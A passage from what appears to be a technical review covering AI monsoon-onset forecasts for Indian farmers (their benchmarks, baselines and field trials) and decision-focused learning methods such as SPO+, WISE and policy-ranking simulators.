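Masiwal and colleagues compared six AI models with IFS, a leading physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The AI models were GraphCast, GenCast and NeuralGCM from Google, FuXi and FuXi-S2S from China, and the European Centre's AIFS. The researchers used forecasts that started twice a week from May until the rains came, as a real forecasting service would. Many evaluations instead start the model shortly before a known onset date, which leaves little room for false alarms.

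They measured the average error in days, the false alarm rate and the miss rate. A predicted onset counts as a false alarm if it is more than three days off, or more than five days off for forecasts 16 to 30 days ahead. The false alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the total number of false alarms and correct forecasts of no onset. The miss rate is the share of actual onsets for which the model predicted no onset in the forecast period.

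The monsoon starts once a year, and most of the models were trained on weather up to about 2018, so the main test period, 2019 to 2024, contained only six onsets. The researchers also tested the models on 1965 to 1978, before most of the training data began, although atmospheric records were poorer before satellites. Two other evaluations covered 2004 to 2021, for which most of the models had forecasts, and all the years from 1965 to 2024.

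In the core monsoon zone of central India, most models' forecasts for the next 15 days were about two days more accurate than the historical average onset date. They also missed fewer onsets and had similar false alarm rates. At 16 to 30 days, most models were about as good as the historical average or worse, though IFS and GenCast kept an advantage for about three weeks.

The models did better on a definition that meteorologists use, based on winds over a region stretching from East Africa to Southeast Asia. On that definition, their errors were three to four days smaller than the baseline's at short range, and most still beat it at 16 to 30 days. Someone who tested the models only on the wind definition could have concluded that they would help farmers a month ahead, but most could not predict local rain that early.

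No model was best on every metric and in every region, and the sample was too small for a firm ranking. The team chose AIFS and NeuralGCM partly for practical reasons. GenCast was among the best but needed about 100 times as much computing, and the code for FuXi-S2S was not public. GraphCast did poorly beyond two weeks, and FuXi had competitive average errors but in some years never predicted an onset. The University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth wrote in its announcement that the two chosen models "consistently outperformed" the others, which is a stronger claim than the benchmark results support.

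The 2025 season was a new test for both:

| Forecast period | Measure | Historical average | AIFS | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 days | Average error | 6.0 days | 2.3 days | 2.5 days |
| | False alarm rate | 17.5% | 3.8% | 8.2% |
| | Miss rate | 39% | 18.5% | 17% |
| 16–30 days | Average error | 6.0 days | 6.8 days | 4.9 days |
| | False alarm rate | 28.6% | 34% | 29.9% |
| | Miss rate | 17.6% | 23.9% | 11.8% |

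AIFS was much better than the historical average at short range and worse on all three measures at long range. These figures come from a single unusual season in one region, so they are weak evidence of which model will be better next year.

None of these measures is a decision loss. Masiwal and colleagues note that a farmer with no savings might care most about false alarms, but they don't estimate how much a false alarm or a miss would hurt a farmer. The benchmark uses a target and metrics relevant to farmers, but it doesn't specify how to weigh false alarms against misses.

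### What the farmer already knows

A farmer without a forecast still has some idea of when the rains will come. The usual baseline, *static climatology*, represents this with the historical distribution of onset dates, which stays the same all season. When the monsoon is late, this baseline ends up giving most of the probability to dates that have already passed, even though the farmer can see that the rains haven't started.

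Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, built a baseline that takes this into account, which they call the *evolving-expectations* model. They smooth 124 years of onset dates into a probability distribution for each area, then condition it on the fact that the onset hasn't happened yet:

$$P(\text{onset next week} \mid \text{none so far}) = \frac{P(\text{onset next week})}{P(\text{no onset by today})}$$

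In one area near 18°N, the chance of an onset in the week after June 26 is 9% under static climatology. The chance that the rains haven't come by June 26 is only about 21%. If they haven't, the chance of an onset in the coming week is 0.09/0.21, or about 42%.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a forecast looks helpful or harmful. Suppose the true chance is 42% and a weather model forecasts 25%. The forecast's expected squared error is 0.27, compared with 0.35 for static climatology and 0.24 for evolving expectations. The forecast scores 23% better than static climatology but 12% worse than evolving expectations, which the farmer could have worked out from old records and the lack of rain.

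Aitken and colleagues argue against sending out forecasts that can't beat the evolving baseline, since some farmers will take a forecast at face value and discard better information of their own. They prove that no farmer can expect to lose from a forecast that is calibrated and already includes whatever the farmer assumes it includes. NeuralGCM's raw forecasts did not beat the evolving baseline. Even after being corrected for overconfidence, the forecasts fell short on some measures at longer lead times. The team concluded that the AI models' forecasts were not good enough to send out on their own for more than a week ahead. The benchmark by Masiwal and colleagues had used static climatology as its baseline, so by the same reasoning it overstated how much the models would add to a farmer's knowledge.

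The evolving baseline is still only a guess at what farmers believe. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (*Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, 2025) asked farmers in the state of Telangana when they expected the monsoon, and some gave dates up to four weeks earlier than others. Few farmers can have a century of rain-gauge data in mind, so a forecast that only matched the baseline might still help many of them. But farmers also hear news and short-range forecasts that the baseline leaves out, and in that respect the baseline is too easy to beat.

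### Combining the models with history

The team solved this by making the evolving-expectations model part of the forecast. Their *blended model* gives the probability that the onset will come in each of the next four weeks, and the probability that it will come later. Its inputs for each week are the evolving-expectations probability, the wettest five days and the driest ten days that AIFS predicts, and the same two rainfall figures from NeuralGCM. A multinomial logistic regression, a standard method for predicting which of several outcomes will occur, learns how much weight to give each input.

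The regression also includes products of the historical probability and the predicted wet spells, so it can give a predicted wet spell more weight at a time of year when such spells usually last. Aitken and colleagues could therefore restore the condition that no long dry spell follow the onset, even though no weather model could forecast rainfall far enough ahead to check it. They also replaced the fixed June 2 cutoff with the date the monsoon reached Kerala that year.

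They tested the blend on 2000 to 2024 by leaving out each year in turn, fitting the regression to the others and forecasting the missing year. For the first week, the blend's Brier score was about 25% better than static climatology's but only about 15% better than the evolving baseline's. The advantage over the evolving baseline shrank in later weeks but lasted through all four. Over all four weeks, the blend's Brier score was 5–10% better than static climatology's, and a related score that gives partial credit for choosing a week close to the right one was 20–25% better.

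Both weather models had been trained on many of those years, which may have made the blend look too good. In tests on 1965 to 1978, the blend's gains were smaller, and its advantage over the evolving baseline lasted three weeks. The 2025 forecasts are the clearest test because the team published each one as it was made. Both of the blend's scores were about 20% better than static climatology's that year, but static climatology did unusually badly because the monsoon stalled.

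The farmer's decision influenced the target, the baseline and the form of the forecast, but it was not part of the training loss. The weather models minimize global errors, and logistic regression fitted in the standard way minimizes log loss.

### One forecast for farmers with different risks

The team sent probabilities because farmers differ in ways that a forecaster can't see. For a farmer with savings, losing a planting might be about as bad as losing a week of the growing season by waiting, so planting makes sense if the chance that the rains have come to stay is above 50%. For a farmer who borrowed to buy seed, losing a planting might be nine times as bad as waiting, which raises the threshold to 90%. If the chance is 70%, the first farmer should plant and the second should wait. If the team told them only whether the monsoon had arrived, a yes may lead the second to plant, and a no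 may lead the first to wait.

Aitken and colleagues prove that a calibrated probability is at least as useful to every farmer as a yes-or-no message based on it. This result holds only if farmers understand the probability. Focus groups found percentages easier to understand when the message also gave them as a number out of 100.

### Do changed decisions show that a forecast helped?

Aitken and colleagues claim that counting the farmers who change their decisions can be a better test of a forecast than measuring yields or profits. One reason is that a trial covers only one season's weather. If a forecast correctly gives an 80% chance of a flood and the flood doesn't come, the trial will record the cost of the precautions and none of their benefit.

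Another reason is that a good forecast can lower average income. In their example, a farmer earns 100 in a normal year and nothing in a drought. Insurance changes these amounts to 81 and 16. The farmer's wellbeing is the square root of income, so a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps. When the chance of drought is 10%, the farmer does better without insurance, averaging 90 in income and 9 in wellbeing. If a forecast rules out drought in 80% of years and gives a 50% chance of it in the rest, the farmer buys insurance only in the risky years. Average wellbeing then rises to 9.3, but average income falls slightly, to 89.7, so measuring only income would make the forecast look harmful.

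They then prove that the number of farmers who can expect to benefit is at least as large as the average number who change a decision in a season. But the proof assumes that the forecasts are calibrated and include what farmers already know, so it can't be used to check either assumption. For example, one model gave a 25% chance when the true chance was 42%. A farmer who prepares the fields whenever the chance is above a third would have prepared them without the forecast, but would wait after reading it. An evaluator who counts changed decisions would count this mistake as a benefit. The proof also assumes that one farmer's choice doesn't affect another's income, which is doubtful if millions of farmers get the same message and many switch to the same crop.

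The Telangana study by Burlig and colleagues was a randomized trial, and it offers a way to test the claim. The researchers assigned 250 villages to receive a monsoon onset forecast, an offer of insurance, or neither. The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research about 40 days before the rains, and predicted an average onset date. It moved farmers' beliefs 26% closer to the date on which the monsoon actually arrived. An earlier version of the study, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation*, gives the effects compared with similar farmers who got neither offer:

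| What the farmer had expected | Land planted | Farm spending | Farm profit | Farm profit where there was no flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier monsoon | −22% | about −10% | −$400 | −$341 |
| About the forecast date | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change | −$96 |
| A later monsoon | +21% | +31% | −$65 | +$498 |

Farmers who learned that the season would be longer than they had expected planted more and were 33% more likely to grow cash crops. Those who learned that it would be shorter planted less. This is good evidence that onset forecasts change planting.

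The profit figures were much harder to interpret. July floods, which the forecast did not cover, destroyed many crops, and the $65 fall in profit has a standard error of $345. Profit would also have been a misleading measure for the farmers who had expected an early monsoon. Their farm profit fell by about 40%, but an index of their overall welfare, covering consumption, assets and savings, rose by 0.14 standard deviations, the most of the three groups.

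So Aitken and colleagues are right that decisions can be easier to measure than profits, and that one season's profits can mislead. But the trial also shows why broader outcomes are worth measuring. Across all farmers, the forecast raised food consumption per person by 7% and the welfare index by 0.06 standard deviations. Both results are only just statistically significant, but they are evidence that the new decisions were good, which a count of changed decisions could not have provided.

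### The 2025 messages

The monsoon reached Kerala on May 24, 2025, eight days early, and news reports led many people to expect early rain everywhere. By May 29 it had stalled, and it did not move north again for more than two weeks. The blended model predicted the pause. The Innovation Commission reports that farmers had no other forecast of it, but the Commission's staff work in the same Chicago research group as some of the forecasters.

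The ministry sent the messages in 13 states, and Odisha's state government also sent recorded voice calls to about a million farmers. Some messages came too late. In seven of the team's forecast areas, each about 200 kilometers across, the rains had met the agricultural definition before the first message went out. In five others, farmers got a message one to three days after the onset. This happened partly because the ministry kept sending forecasts until the meteorological department, which used a different definition, had declared the monsoon's arrival.

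In phone surveys in two states, 31–52% of farmers reported adjusting their planting decisions, according to a government statement carried by Asia Insurance Post. The statement mentions no comparison group, and farmers adjust their plans to the weather every year anyway.

Odisha did randomize part of its program. PxD, the nonprofit that helped design the messages, describes the trial in a registry entry, *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*. Farmers in 57 blocks (administrative units smaller than a district) got both voice calls and texts, while farmers in another 61 got only texts. Researchers surveyed about 2,000 of them about planting and crop losses. But Harigaya (2025), in *Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)*, notes that the ministry sent texts to farmers in all the blocks, so the comparison can show only what the calls added. Neither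 entry gives results.

The effect of the 2025 texts is therefore unknown. The Telangana trial tested a different forecast, which farmers received through a respected crop research institute, and a text message may have less influence. According to the Innovation Commission, farmers changed their behavior in response to weather forecasts in five of six randomized trials. In the sixth, in Maharashtra, farmers got forecasts by text and did nothing differently, possibly because they were receiving up to a hundred messages a month.

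Michael Kremer, an economist who helped lead the project, estimated that such programs probably generate more than $100 for farmers per dollar spent. The 2025 forecasts cost about $0.027 per farmer in total, so an average gain of $2.70 per farmer would amount to $100 per dollar. That gain is plausible, since four trials of other weather services found gains of $5 to $141 per farmer, but nobody has measured the gain from the 2025 forecasts.

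The Telangana trial also can't show how much of the benefit depends on the AI models. To find out, researchers could randomly assign villages to receive either the blended forecast or the evolving-expectations probabilities, which require only rainfall records, and compare what the farmers plant and how they fare.

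## Training a model on the cost of its decisions

The monsoon team took farmers' decisions into account almost everywhere except in the training loss. *Decision-focused learning* includes decisions in the loss as well, by fitting the model to minimize the cost of the actions people take based on its forecasts.

### The argument and its premises

The case for doing this has four premises:

1. People will use the forecast for one decision and nothing else.
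2. The modeller knows what each action costs in each outcome, and these costs will stay the same.
3. The model will make errors somewhere, however much data it gets.
4. An algorithm can find a model with a lower decision loss from the available data, and the improvement carries over to new cases.

If a forecast serves a single decision with known costs, the decision loss measures everything its users want from it. If the model is also bound to make errors, the modeller should put them where they do the least harm. Training on the decision loss does this, provided an algorithm can minimise that loss. In the snow example, no straight line fits all six trips, but line B's errors, unlike line A's, are harmless. Critics dispute all four premises, as later sections explain.

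*Combinatorial Optimization Augmented Machine Learning* (Schiffer, Hoppe and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery company that plans truck routes from forecasts of customer demand. An ordinary training loss penalizes a forecast that is 5% too low as much as one that is 5% too high. But a truck that runs out of room forces the company to send a second one, while a little spare room costs almost nothing. The company could partly solve this by forecasting a high quantile of demand, as the festival stall did. However, the harm from underestimating one customer's demand also depends on how full the truck is, which depends on every other customer along the route. No standard summary of one customer's demand captures that, so training on the cost of the whole plan is attractive.

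### Forecasts that lead to the same action

Most research on decision-focused learning concerns decisions whose cost is linear in the unknown quantities, such as choosing a route. Suppose a driver can choose among three roads that will take 1, 1.2 and 3 hours. The decision loss can take only three values, which are 0 if the forecast makes the first road look fastest, 0.2 if it favors the second, and 2 if it favors the third.

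One can picture a forecast as a point in a space with one dimension for each unknown cost. For each action $w_j$, some region of this space contains all the forecasts that make $w_j$ the best choice:

$$N_j = \{\hat c : \hat c^\top w_j \le \hat c^\top w \ \text{ for every allowed } w\}$$

This region is a *cone*, meaning that multiplying every cost in a forecast by the same positive number keeps the forecast inside it. With two roads, the forecasts fill a plane, and the line where both roads take equally long splits it into two cones. Researchers often test their methods on a five-by-five grid of junctions, where a forecast consists of 40 costs, one for each stretch of street. A traveller who only goes south or east can choose among 70 routes, so the 40-dimensional space divides into 70 cones. Liu points out that a decision is wrong only when the forecast and the true costs lie in different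 cones. The problem therefore resembles sorting cases into classes, with larger penalties for worse mistakes.

As with the snowbound driver, the decision loss is flat until the action changes and then jumps, so it is flat inside each cone and jumps at the edges. *Gradient descent*, the standard way to train neural networks, doesn't work on such a loss. It moves a model's parameters in small steps down the slope of the loss, so if it started from line A, where there is no slope, it would never leave. Averaging over the uncertainty in the true costs doesn't help, because the jumps come from the forecast, and Liu shows that the expected decision loss is also flat almost everywhere.

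### The SPO+ loss

Elmachtoub and Grigas got around this with a surrogate loss they called SPO+, after "smart predict, then optimize":

$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}}(\hat c, c) = \max_{w}\,\{(c - 2\hat c)^\top w\} + 2\hat c^\top w^*(c) - c^\top w^*(c)$$

To see where it comes from, note that the action chosen on a forecast must look at least as cheap, according to that forecast, as the truly best action. So $\hat c^\top w^*(c) - \hat c^\top w^*(\hat c)$ is never negative, and adding twice this amount to the decision loss can't lower it:

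$$\ell_{\text{decision}}(\hat c, c) \;\le\; (c-2\hat c)^\top w^*(\hat c) + 2\hat c^\top w^*(c) - c^\top w^*(c)$$

Replacing $w^*(\hat c)$ in the first term with whichever action makes that term largest gives SPO+. It is therefore never smaller than the decision loss. It is also *convex* in the forecast, which means it has no separate valleys for gradient descent to get stuck in, and it has a usable slope:

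$$2\,\bigl[\,w^*(c) - w^*(2\hat c - c)\,\bigr]$$

The expression $2\hat c - c$ equals the true costs plus twice the forecast error. So each training step doubles the error, finds the best plan under the resulting costs, and compares it with the truly best plan. The step changes the forecast only if the two plans differ, lowering the forecast costs of what the truly best plan uses and raising those of what the mistaken plan uses. A forecast therefore needs a safety margin, because it has to lead to the right plan even when its error is doubled. Schiffer and colleagues trace this idea to the structured hinge loss, developed about two decades earlier for support vector machines, a type of classifier that also aims for a safety margin.

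This example uses line A from the first section, $\hat y = 3 - 0.6x$, and fixes the main road's travel time at one hour. When the side road actually takes 0.6 hours, the SPO+ loss is $\max(0,\, 2\hat y - 1.6)$, which is zero only if the forecast is 0.8 hours or less. The table shows one step of gradient descent.

| Hours since snow stopped | Side road's true cost | Line A forecast | Forecast with error doubled | SPO+ | Slope of SPO+ | Forecast after one step |
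|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | −1.6 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 | −2.7 |

The SPO+ loss has a nonzero slope only for the trips at two and three hours. Raising the line's intercept by one unit would add 2 + 2 = 4 to the total SPO+ loss, and raising its gradient by one unit would add 2 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 10. With a step size of 0.05, the intercept falls by 0.2 and the gradient by 0.5, giving $\hat y = 2.8 - 1.1x$. The new line leads to the right road on all six trips, so the total decision loss falls from 0.8 to 0. But the average squared error rises from 0.60 to 3.43, and the model now forecasts that the side road will take −2.7 hours at five hours, so its forecasts can't be used to plan when to leave home.

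SPO+ can also mislead. Line B had no decision loss, but its total SPO+ loss is 4.0, worse than line A's 2.8, because some of its forecasts are only just on the right side of 1. A more serious problem can arise even when the model is free to take any shape. Suppose the side road takes half an hour with probability 0.6 and two and a half hours with probability 0.4. Its mean travel time is 1.3 hours, so the driver should take the main road. Minimizing squared error would give a forecast of 1.3 and the right decision. But the expected SPO+ loss is lowest at a forecast of 0.75, so the driver would take the side road. In this two-road problem, SPO+ follows the median travel time instead of the mean. Elmachtoub and Grigas proved that minimizing SPO+ leads to the best decisions under conditions that include costs distributed symmetrically around their mean, which makes the mean and median equal.

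### Other ways to create a slope

A second approach is to smooth the decision itself. Add a term $R(w)$ that penalizes extreme plans, with a weight $\alpha$:

$$\tilde w(\hat c) = \arg\min_w\; \hat c^\top w + \alpha R(w)$$

The best plan now changes gradually with the forecast, so the modeller can calculate the slope of the plan's true cost by differentiating the equations that hold at the optimum, as Donti and colleagues had done for problems that were already smooth. With a common choice of $R$, the driver divides trips between the two roads, taking the side road with probability $1/(1+e^{(\hat y - 1)/\alpha})$.

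Choosing $\alpha$ is difficult. If it is 0.1, then on the trip at three hours, where line A forecasts 1.2, the driver takes the side road 12% of the time, and the expected cost has a slope of 0.42. On the trip at two hours, where the forecast is 1.8, the slope is 0.001, so training hardly corrects the larger error. Raising $\alpha$ to 1 gives both trips a slope of about 0.09. But training then fits the model to a driver who takes the side road 31% of the time when the forecast is 1.8, whereas the real driver never would.

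Random noise has a similar effect. The modeller adds noise to the forecast several times, solves the problem each time, and averages the plans. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 hours, a forecast of 1.2 hours leads to the side road about 25% of the time, and a small change in the forecast changes that share. The perturbed Fenchel–Young loss and I-MLE both work this way. A related method, DBB, adds a multiple of the true values to the forecast, solves the problem a second time, and uses the difference between the two plans in place of a slope.

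All these methods have to call a *solver*, the program that finds the best plan, repeatedly. Some researchers reduce the number of calls by learning the loss. Liu describes a method that tries forecasts around each true cost, records their decision losses, and fits a simple convex function to them, which then serves as the training loss. Others train a neural network to imitate the solver, although any mistakes in the imitation then affect training. Ranking methods keep a list of plans found so far and train the model to rank them by true cost. Some modellers keep an ordinary accuracy loss but give more weight to the cases that matter most for the decision, as a project in Sierra Leone did (described in a later section).

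### Eleven methods on seven problems

The most thorough comparison of these methods for several years was a survey by Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2024), *Decision-Focused Learning: Foundations, State of the Art, Benchmark and Future Opportunities*. It tested ten decision-focused methods and ordinary accuracy training. For each method, including accuracy training, the researchers tried a range of settings and kept the one with the lowest decision loss on validation data, then repeated the training ten times from different starting points. The decision therefore influenced which accuracy-trained model they used. The search was more thorough for some methods than others, since accuracy training and SPO+ had only a learning rate to tune, with eight possible values, while the stated ranges for I-MLE allow 576 combinations.

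In the table, the QPTL method smooths the decision with a quadratic penalty, and the MAP method contrasts the truly best plan with others on a stored list.

| Problem | Lowest decision loss | How accuracy training compared |
|---|---|---|
| Routes on a five-by-five grid | Accuracy training when a linear model was correct, Fenchel–Young when it was most wrong | Went from best to worse than all but one method |
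| Investment portfolios | SPO+ or ranking methods in most versions | Close behind SPO+, and better than four other methods |
| Routes across maps from a computer game | A ranking method for most map sizes | Much worse than every decision-focused method |
| Scheduling jobs around electricity prices | SPO+, Fenchel–Young, I-MLE, MAP and one ranking method, all close together | Worse than these, better than two other ranking methods |
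| Picking the most valuable half-hours within a limit | QPTL at the lowest limit, DBB at the two higher ones | Worse than five methods |
| Matching articles that cite each other | I-MLE or QPTL | About as good as most methods in two of three versions |

The seventh problem, selecting a subset of items, had no recorded costs that a model could be trained to predict accurately, so it isn't relevant to the comparison.

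The grid problem is the clearest test of the third premise, that the model must be wrong somewhere. The researchers generated travel costs from polynomials of increasing degree and always fitted a linear model. At degree 1 the linear model was correct, and accuracy training had the lowest decision loss, with SPO+ slightly behind and the other, more complicated methods considerably worse. At degree 2 accuracy training and SPO+ tied. From degree 4 upward the best decision-focused methods beat accuracy training, and by degree 8 nearly all of them did. Decision-focused training therefore had an advantage only once the linear model was wrong enough.

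The game maps show that a flexible model doesn't always remove the problem. In that test, a neural network used an image of the terrain to estimate the cost of crossing each square. Training it for accuracy worked so badly that Mandi and colleagues had to change the scale of their plots to fit the results in, and the results got worse as the maps grew from 12 to 30 squares across. On a larger map, the same average error has more chances to change part of the route.

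In the benchmark, decision-focused learning did not consistently beat accuracy training. On portfolios, four decision-focused methods did worse than accuracy training, possibly because they were designed for linear constraints and the limit on risk was quadratic. On the article-matching problem, every method's plans fell more than 80% short of the best possible. SPO+ performed the most consistently, although it was often not the best. Someone choosing a method for a new problem would need to try several and compare their decision losses on held-out data.

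In the scheduling problem, training with SPO+, DBB, I-MLE or Fenchel–Young took almost 100 times as long as training for accuracy, because the solver had to find a new schedule for every training case on every pass through the data. The hardest schedule took a tenth of a second to solve. Ranking methods and MAP were much faster because they called the solver only 5% of the time and otherwise reused stored schedules.

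### Cheaper training

By 2026 researchers had found ways to avoid the solver almost entirely. Two methods, LAVA and CaVE, need the best action for each past case but little or no solving after that. Wan and Liu (2026), in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, removed even this requirement. They started from two facts about linear decisions. Doubling every forecast cost changes no decision, and doubling every true cost doubles the decision loss. So the model needs to learn only the relative sizes of the costs, and cases with large costs should count for more. Their loss, called WISE, applies both ideas to squared error:

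$$\ell_{\text{WISE}}(\hat c, c) = \lVert c \rVert \cdot \left\lVert \hat c - \frac{c}{\lVert c \rVert} \right\rVert^2$$

Here $\lVert c \rVert$ is the length of the cost vector, the square root of the sum of the squared costs. A model that can represent any function and minimizes WISE forecasts the mean costs divided by the average length of the cost vector. This division leaves the relative costs unchanged, so the forecast leads to the right action even when the costs are skewed in the way that made SPO+ fail.

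Suppose we use WISE to fit one straight line for each road on the six snow trips. The side road then becomes the better choice after about two hours and 45 minutes, compared with three hours and 20 minutes for line A. The driver now chooses wrongly only once, and the total decision loss falls from 0.8 to 0.4. It doesn't fall to zero because the formula for WISE doesn't include which actions are available. WISE would give the same forecasts for any linear decision involving these costs, so the fit can't be tailored to one particular choice.

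On the five-by-five grid, Wan and Liu found that WISE trained 4 to 100 times faster than the decision-focused methods they compared it with. Its decisions were better than those of the other methods when the model was nearly correct, and similar when the model was badly wrong. On a problem of packing valuable items within two limits, WISE clearly beat both SPO+ and squared error when there were only 100 to 400 training cases. The differences were smaller on portfolios.

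*PolyStepOR* (Nguyen, Gust and Le, 2026) keeps the solver but doesn't use slopes. It tries changing the model's parameters in several directions, calculates what the resulting decisions would have cost, and moves the parameters in the directions that lowered the cost. The changes have to be large enough to alter a decision, so lowering line A by 0.3 would help but lowering it by 0.1 would not.

This approach doesn't require anyone to know the best decision for past cases, which can be very slow to compute. When dividing a city into delivery districts, for example, finding the best plan for 60 small areas can take about 400 days on a single processor core. Nguyen and colleagues trained on the estimated delivery costs of candidate plans instead, and matched an existing method that had learned from the best plans for small cities. The average cost was 554.0 against 557.7, a difference that could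 easily be due to chance. On a much larger map of the Paris region, their plan cost 2.2% less, but this compares the best of their ten runs with a single published figure.

They also ran their method on five problems from the 2024 benchmark. On portfolios, its decision loss was 39% lower than that of SPO+, and on two of the problems based on electricity prices it was about as good as the best earlier method. The method did less well on the grid, where nine of ten runs at degree 8 used up their allotted steps before training settled. Training still needs many solver calls, so the method makes most sense when checking a plan takes much less computation than finding the best one.

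Nguyen and colleagues also considered forecasts of quantities that determine which plans are possible, which SPO+ can't handle. For example, someone loading a van may have to guess its capacity, then unload some items, at a penalty, if the guess was too high. With the highest penalty, their method had a relative decision loss of 0.48, including the penalty, compared with 2.52 for training on accuracy. But the two methods performed nearly the same in a problem about buying ore to make brass. With either method, more than half the purchases contained too little metal and needed correcting.

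### Costs that keep changing

These methods train once on a fixed set of past cases. *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where the relationship between features and costs changes over time. In each round, the decision maker sees the features, forecasts the costs, acts, learns the true costs and updates the model. The method smooths the decision to obtain a slope, as described above, and reduces the smoothing at a carefully chosen rate.

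Capitaine and colleagues propose two ways of updating the model. One refits it to all past rounds with random noise added, and its benchmark is the best single model in hindsight. The other takes one gradient step per round, and its benchmark is a sequence of models, each the best for its own round. They prove that for both methods, the total extra cost relative to the benchmark grows more slowly than the number of rounds. These are the first guarantees of this kind for decision-focused learning. In simulations of a packing problem, both methods beat versions of SPO+ and accuracy training that also updated every round.

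The guarantees still require conditions to be stable, though less strictly. The available actions have to remain the same, and the best action must rarely be nearly tied with the second best. The decision maker also has to learn what every action would have cost, including those not taken. A driver who took the main road might easily use a traffic app to find out how long the side road took that day, but a company that turned down a supplier may never learn how reliable that supplier would have been.

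### Simulators that rank policies

Some decisions are too complicated for a single forecast. A doctor choosing a course of cancer treatment wants to know how the disease would develop under each option, and may use a *digital twin*, a computer model that simulates the patient over time. Developers usually train such simulators to predict each next step accurately, but the doctor uses them mainly to compare *policies*, which are rules for what to do at each stage.

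In *DT²*, Amad and van der Schaar (2026) prove that if a simulator can't represent the true system exactly, its most accurate version ranks some set of policies wrongly under some way of valuing their results. This doesn't show that the ranking is wrong for the policies a doctor is actually considering, but one of their examples shows how it could be. An action $a$ changes the state of a system by $a - a^3$ on average, and the simulator can represent only a straight line. If the actions in the training data are spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5, the best-fitting line has a slope of about −0.35, because the large actions dominate the fit. The simulator therefore predicts that an action of 0.58 will lower the state and −0.58 will raise it, when the opposite is true. If a higher state is better, it ranks the policies in reverse order.

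Their solution adds a penalty for wrong rankings to the usual training loss. The true ranking is rarely known, so they first estimate the value of each policy from past records using *fitted Q-evaluation*, a method that estimates long-run results without simulating them. Let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the estimated difference in value between policies $i$ and $j$, and $\hat\Delta_{ij}$ the difference according to the simulator. The new training loss is

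$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal L_{\text{sim}} + \lambda\Bigl(1 - \operatorname{average}_{ij}\,\tanh\tfrac{\Delta_{ij}}{\alpha}\,\tanh\tfrac{\hat\Delta_{ij}}{\alpha}\Bigr)$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{sim}}$ is the usual simulation error and $\lambda$ sets how much the ranking counts. The function $\tanh$ rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the penalty is small when the two differences have the same sign. Simply counting wrongly ordered pairs would bring back the flat stretches and jumps of the decision loss. Pairs of policies with nearly equal values have little influence, since confusing them does little harm.

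Amad and van der Schaar tested this on six simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk, using five types of neural network. On average, the loss from choosing the policy the simulator rated highest fell from 4.08 to 1.88, while the squared error of its predictions rose by 17%. In a simulation of cancer treatment with five treatment plans, the loss fell from 59.6 to 27.0 and the squared error rose by only 2%. The ranking of policies not used in training also improved, though by less. These networks may have been flexible enough to represent the true system, so the benefit doesn't seem limited to very simple models.

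However, much of the improvement comes from the value estimates that supervise the training. Fitted Q-evaluation alone led to a better choice of policy than the new simulators in three of the six control tasks and a worse one in the other three. Someone who only wants to pick a policy could therefore consider skipping the simulator. The simulator's advantage is that a doctor can check the course of illness it predicts under each treatment and disregard any prediction that is medically impossible.

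## When training for accuracy gives better decisions

The case for training on decision loss assumes that costs are known and stable, that the model must be wrong somewhere, and that the available data are enough to find a model with a lower decision loss. If one of these assumptions fails, a model trained for accuracy can lead to better decisions, even when the only goal is to minimize decision loss.

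### Learning from cases far from the cutoff

Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, compared the two kinds of training on a problem small enough to work through by hand. With roads in place of their abstract costs, it goes as follows. A feature $x$ is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. The side road takes $x$ hours longer than the main road on average, so the driver should take it when $x$ is below 0. On any given day the difference also varies randomly, with a standard deviation of one hour. The modeller knows that the average difference rises one-for-one with $x$ and has to learn only the cutoff $\theta$ at which it crosses zero:

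$$\text{forecast difference} = x - \theta$$

Suppose the modeller puts the cutoff at 0.2 instead of 0. The driver then chooses the wrong road whenever $x$ is between 0 and 0.2, which happens on one trip in ten and makes those trips 0.1 hours longer on average. The average decision loss is 0.01 hours per trip. For a cutoff at $\theta$, it is $\theta^2/4$.

Suppose the modeller has records of 1,000 trips. For each trip, $x$ minus the observed difference is an estimate of the cutoff, however far $x$ is from 0. Minimizing squared error sets $\theta$ to the average of these 1,000 estimates, which has a typical error of only about 0.03.

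Training on decision loss means choosing the cutoff that would have led to the shortest total travel time on those trips. Cutoffs of 0 and 0.2 lead to different roads on only about 100 of the 1,000 trips, so the other 900 can't help the modeller choose between them. On those 100 trips, the wrong cutoff should add 10 hours to the total travel time. But this difference has a standard deviation of 10 hours, so the wrong cutoff will look better about one time in six.

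Hu and colleagues simulated this problem 500 times at each of many sample sizes, from 32 to 2,048. The average decision loss fell roughly in proportion to $1/n$ with accuracy training and $1/n^{2/3}$ with decision training, where $n$ is the number of past cases. Cutting the loss to a tenth therefore takes about 10 times as much data with accuracy training and about 32 times as much with decision training.

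They also proved a general version for decisions with linear costs. Let $\alpha$ measure how rare near-ties are, so that the chance of the second-best action being within $\delta$ of the best is at most proportional to $\delta^\alpha$. If the model can represent the true average costs, and some technical conditions hold, the decision loss shrinks at least as fast as

$$\text{accuracy training: } n^{-\frac{1+\alpha}{2}} \qquad\qquad \text{decision training: } n^{-\frac{1+\alpha}{2+\alpha}}$$

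apart from logarithmic factors. In the road problem $\alpha$ is 1, which gives the two rates in the simulation. When near-ties can be arbitrarily common, $\alpha$ is 0 and both rates are $1/\sqrt{n}$, so an analysis that allows for the worst possible case finds no difference between the two kinds of training.

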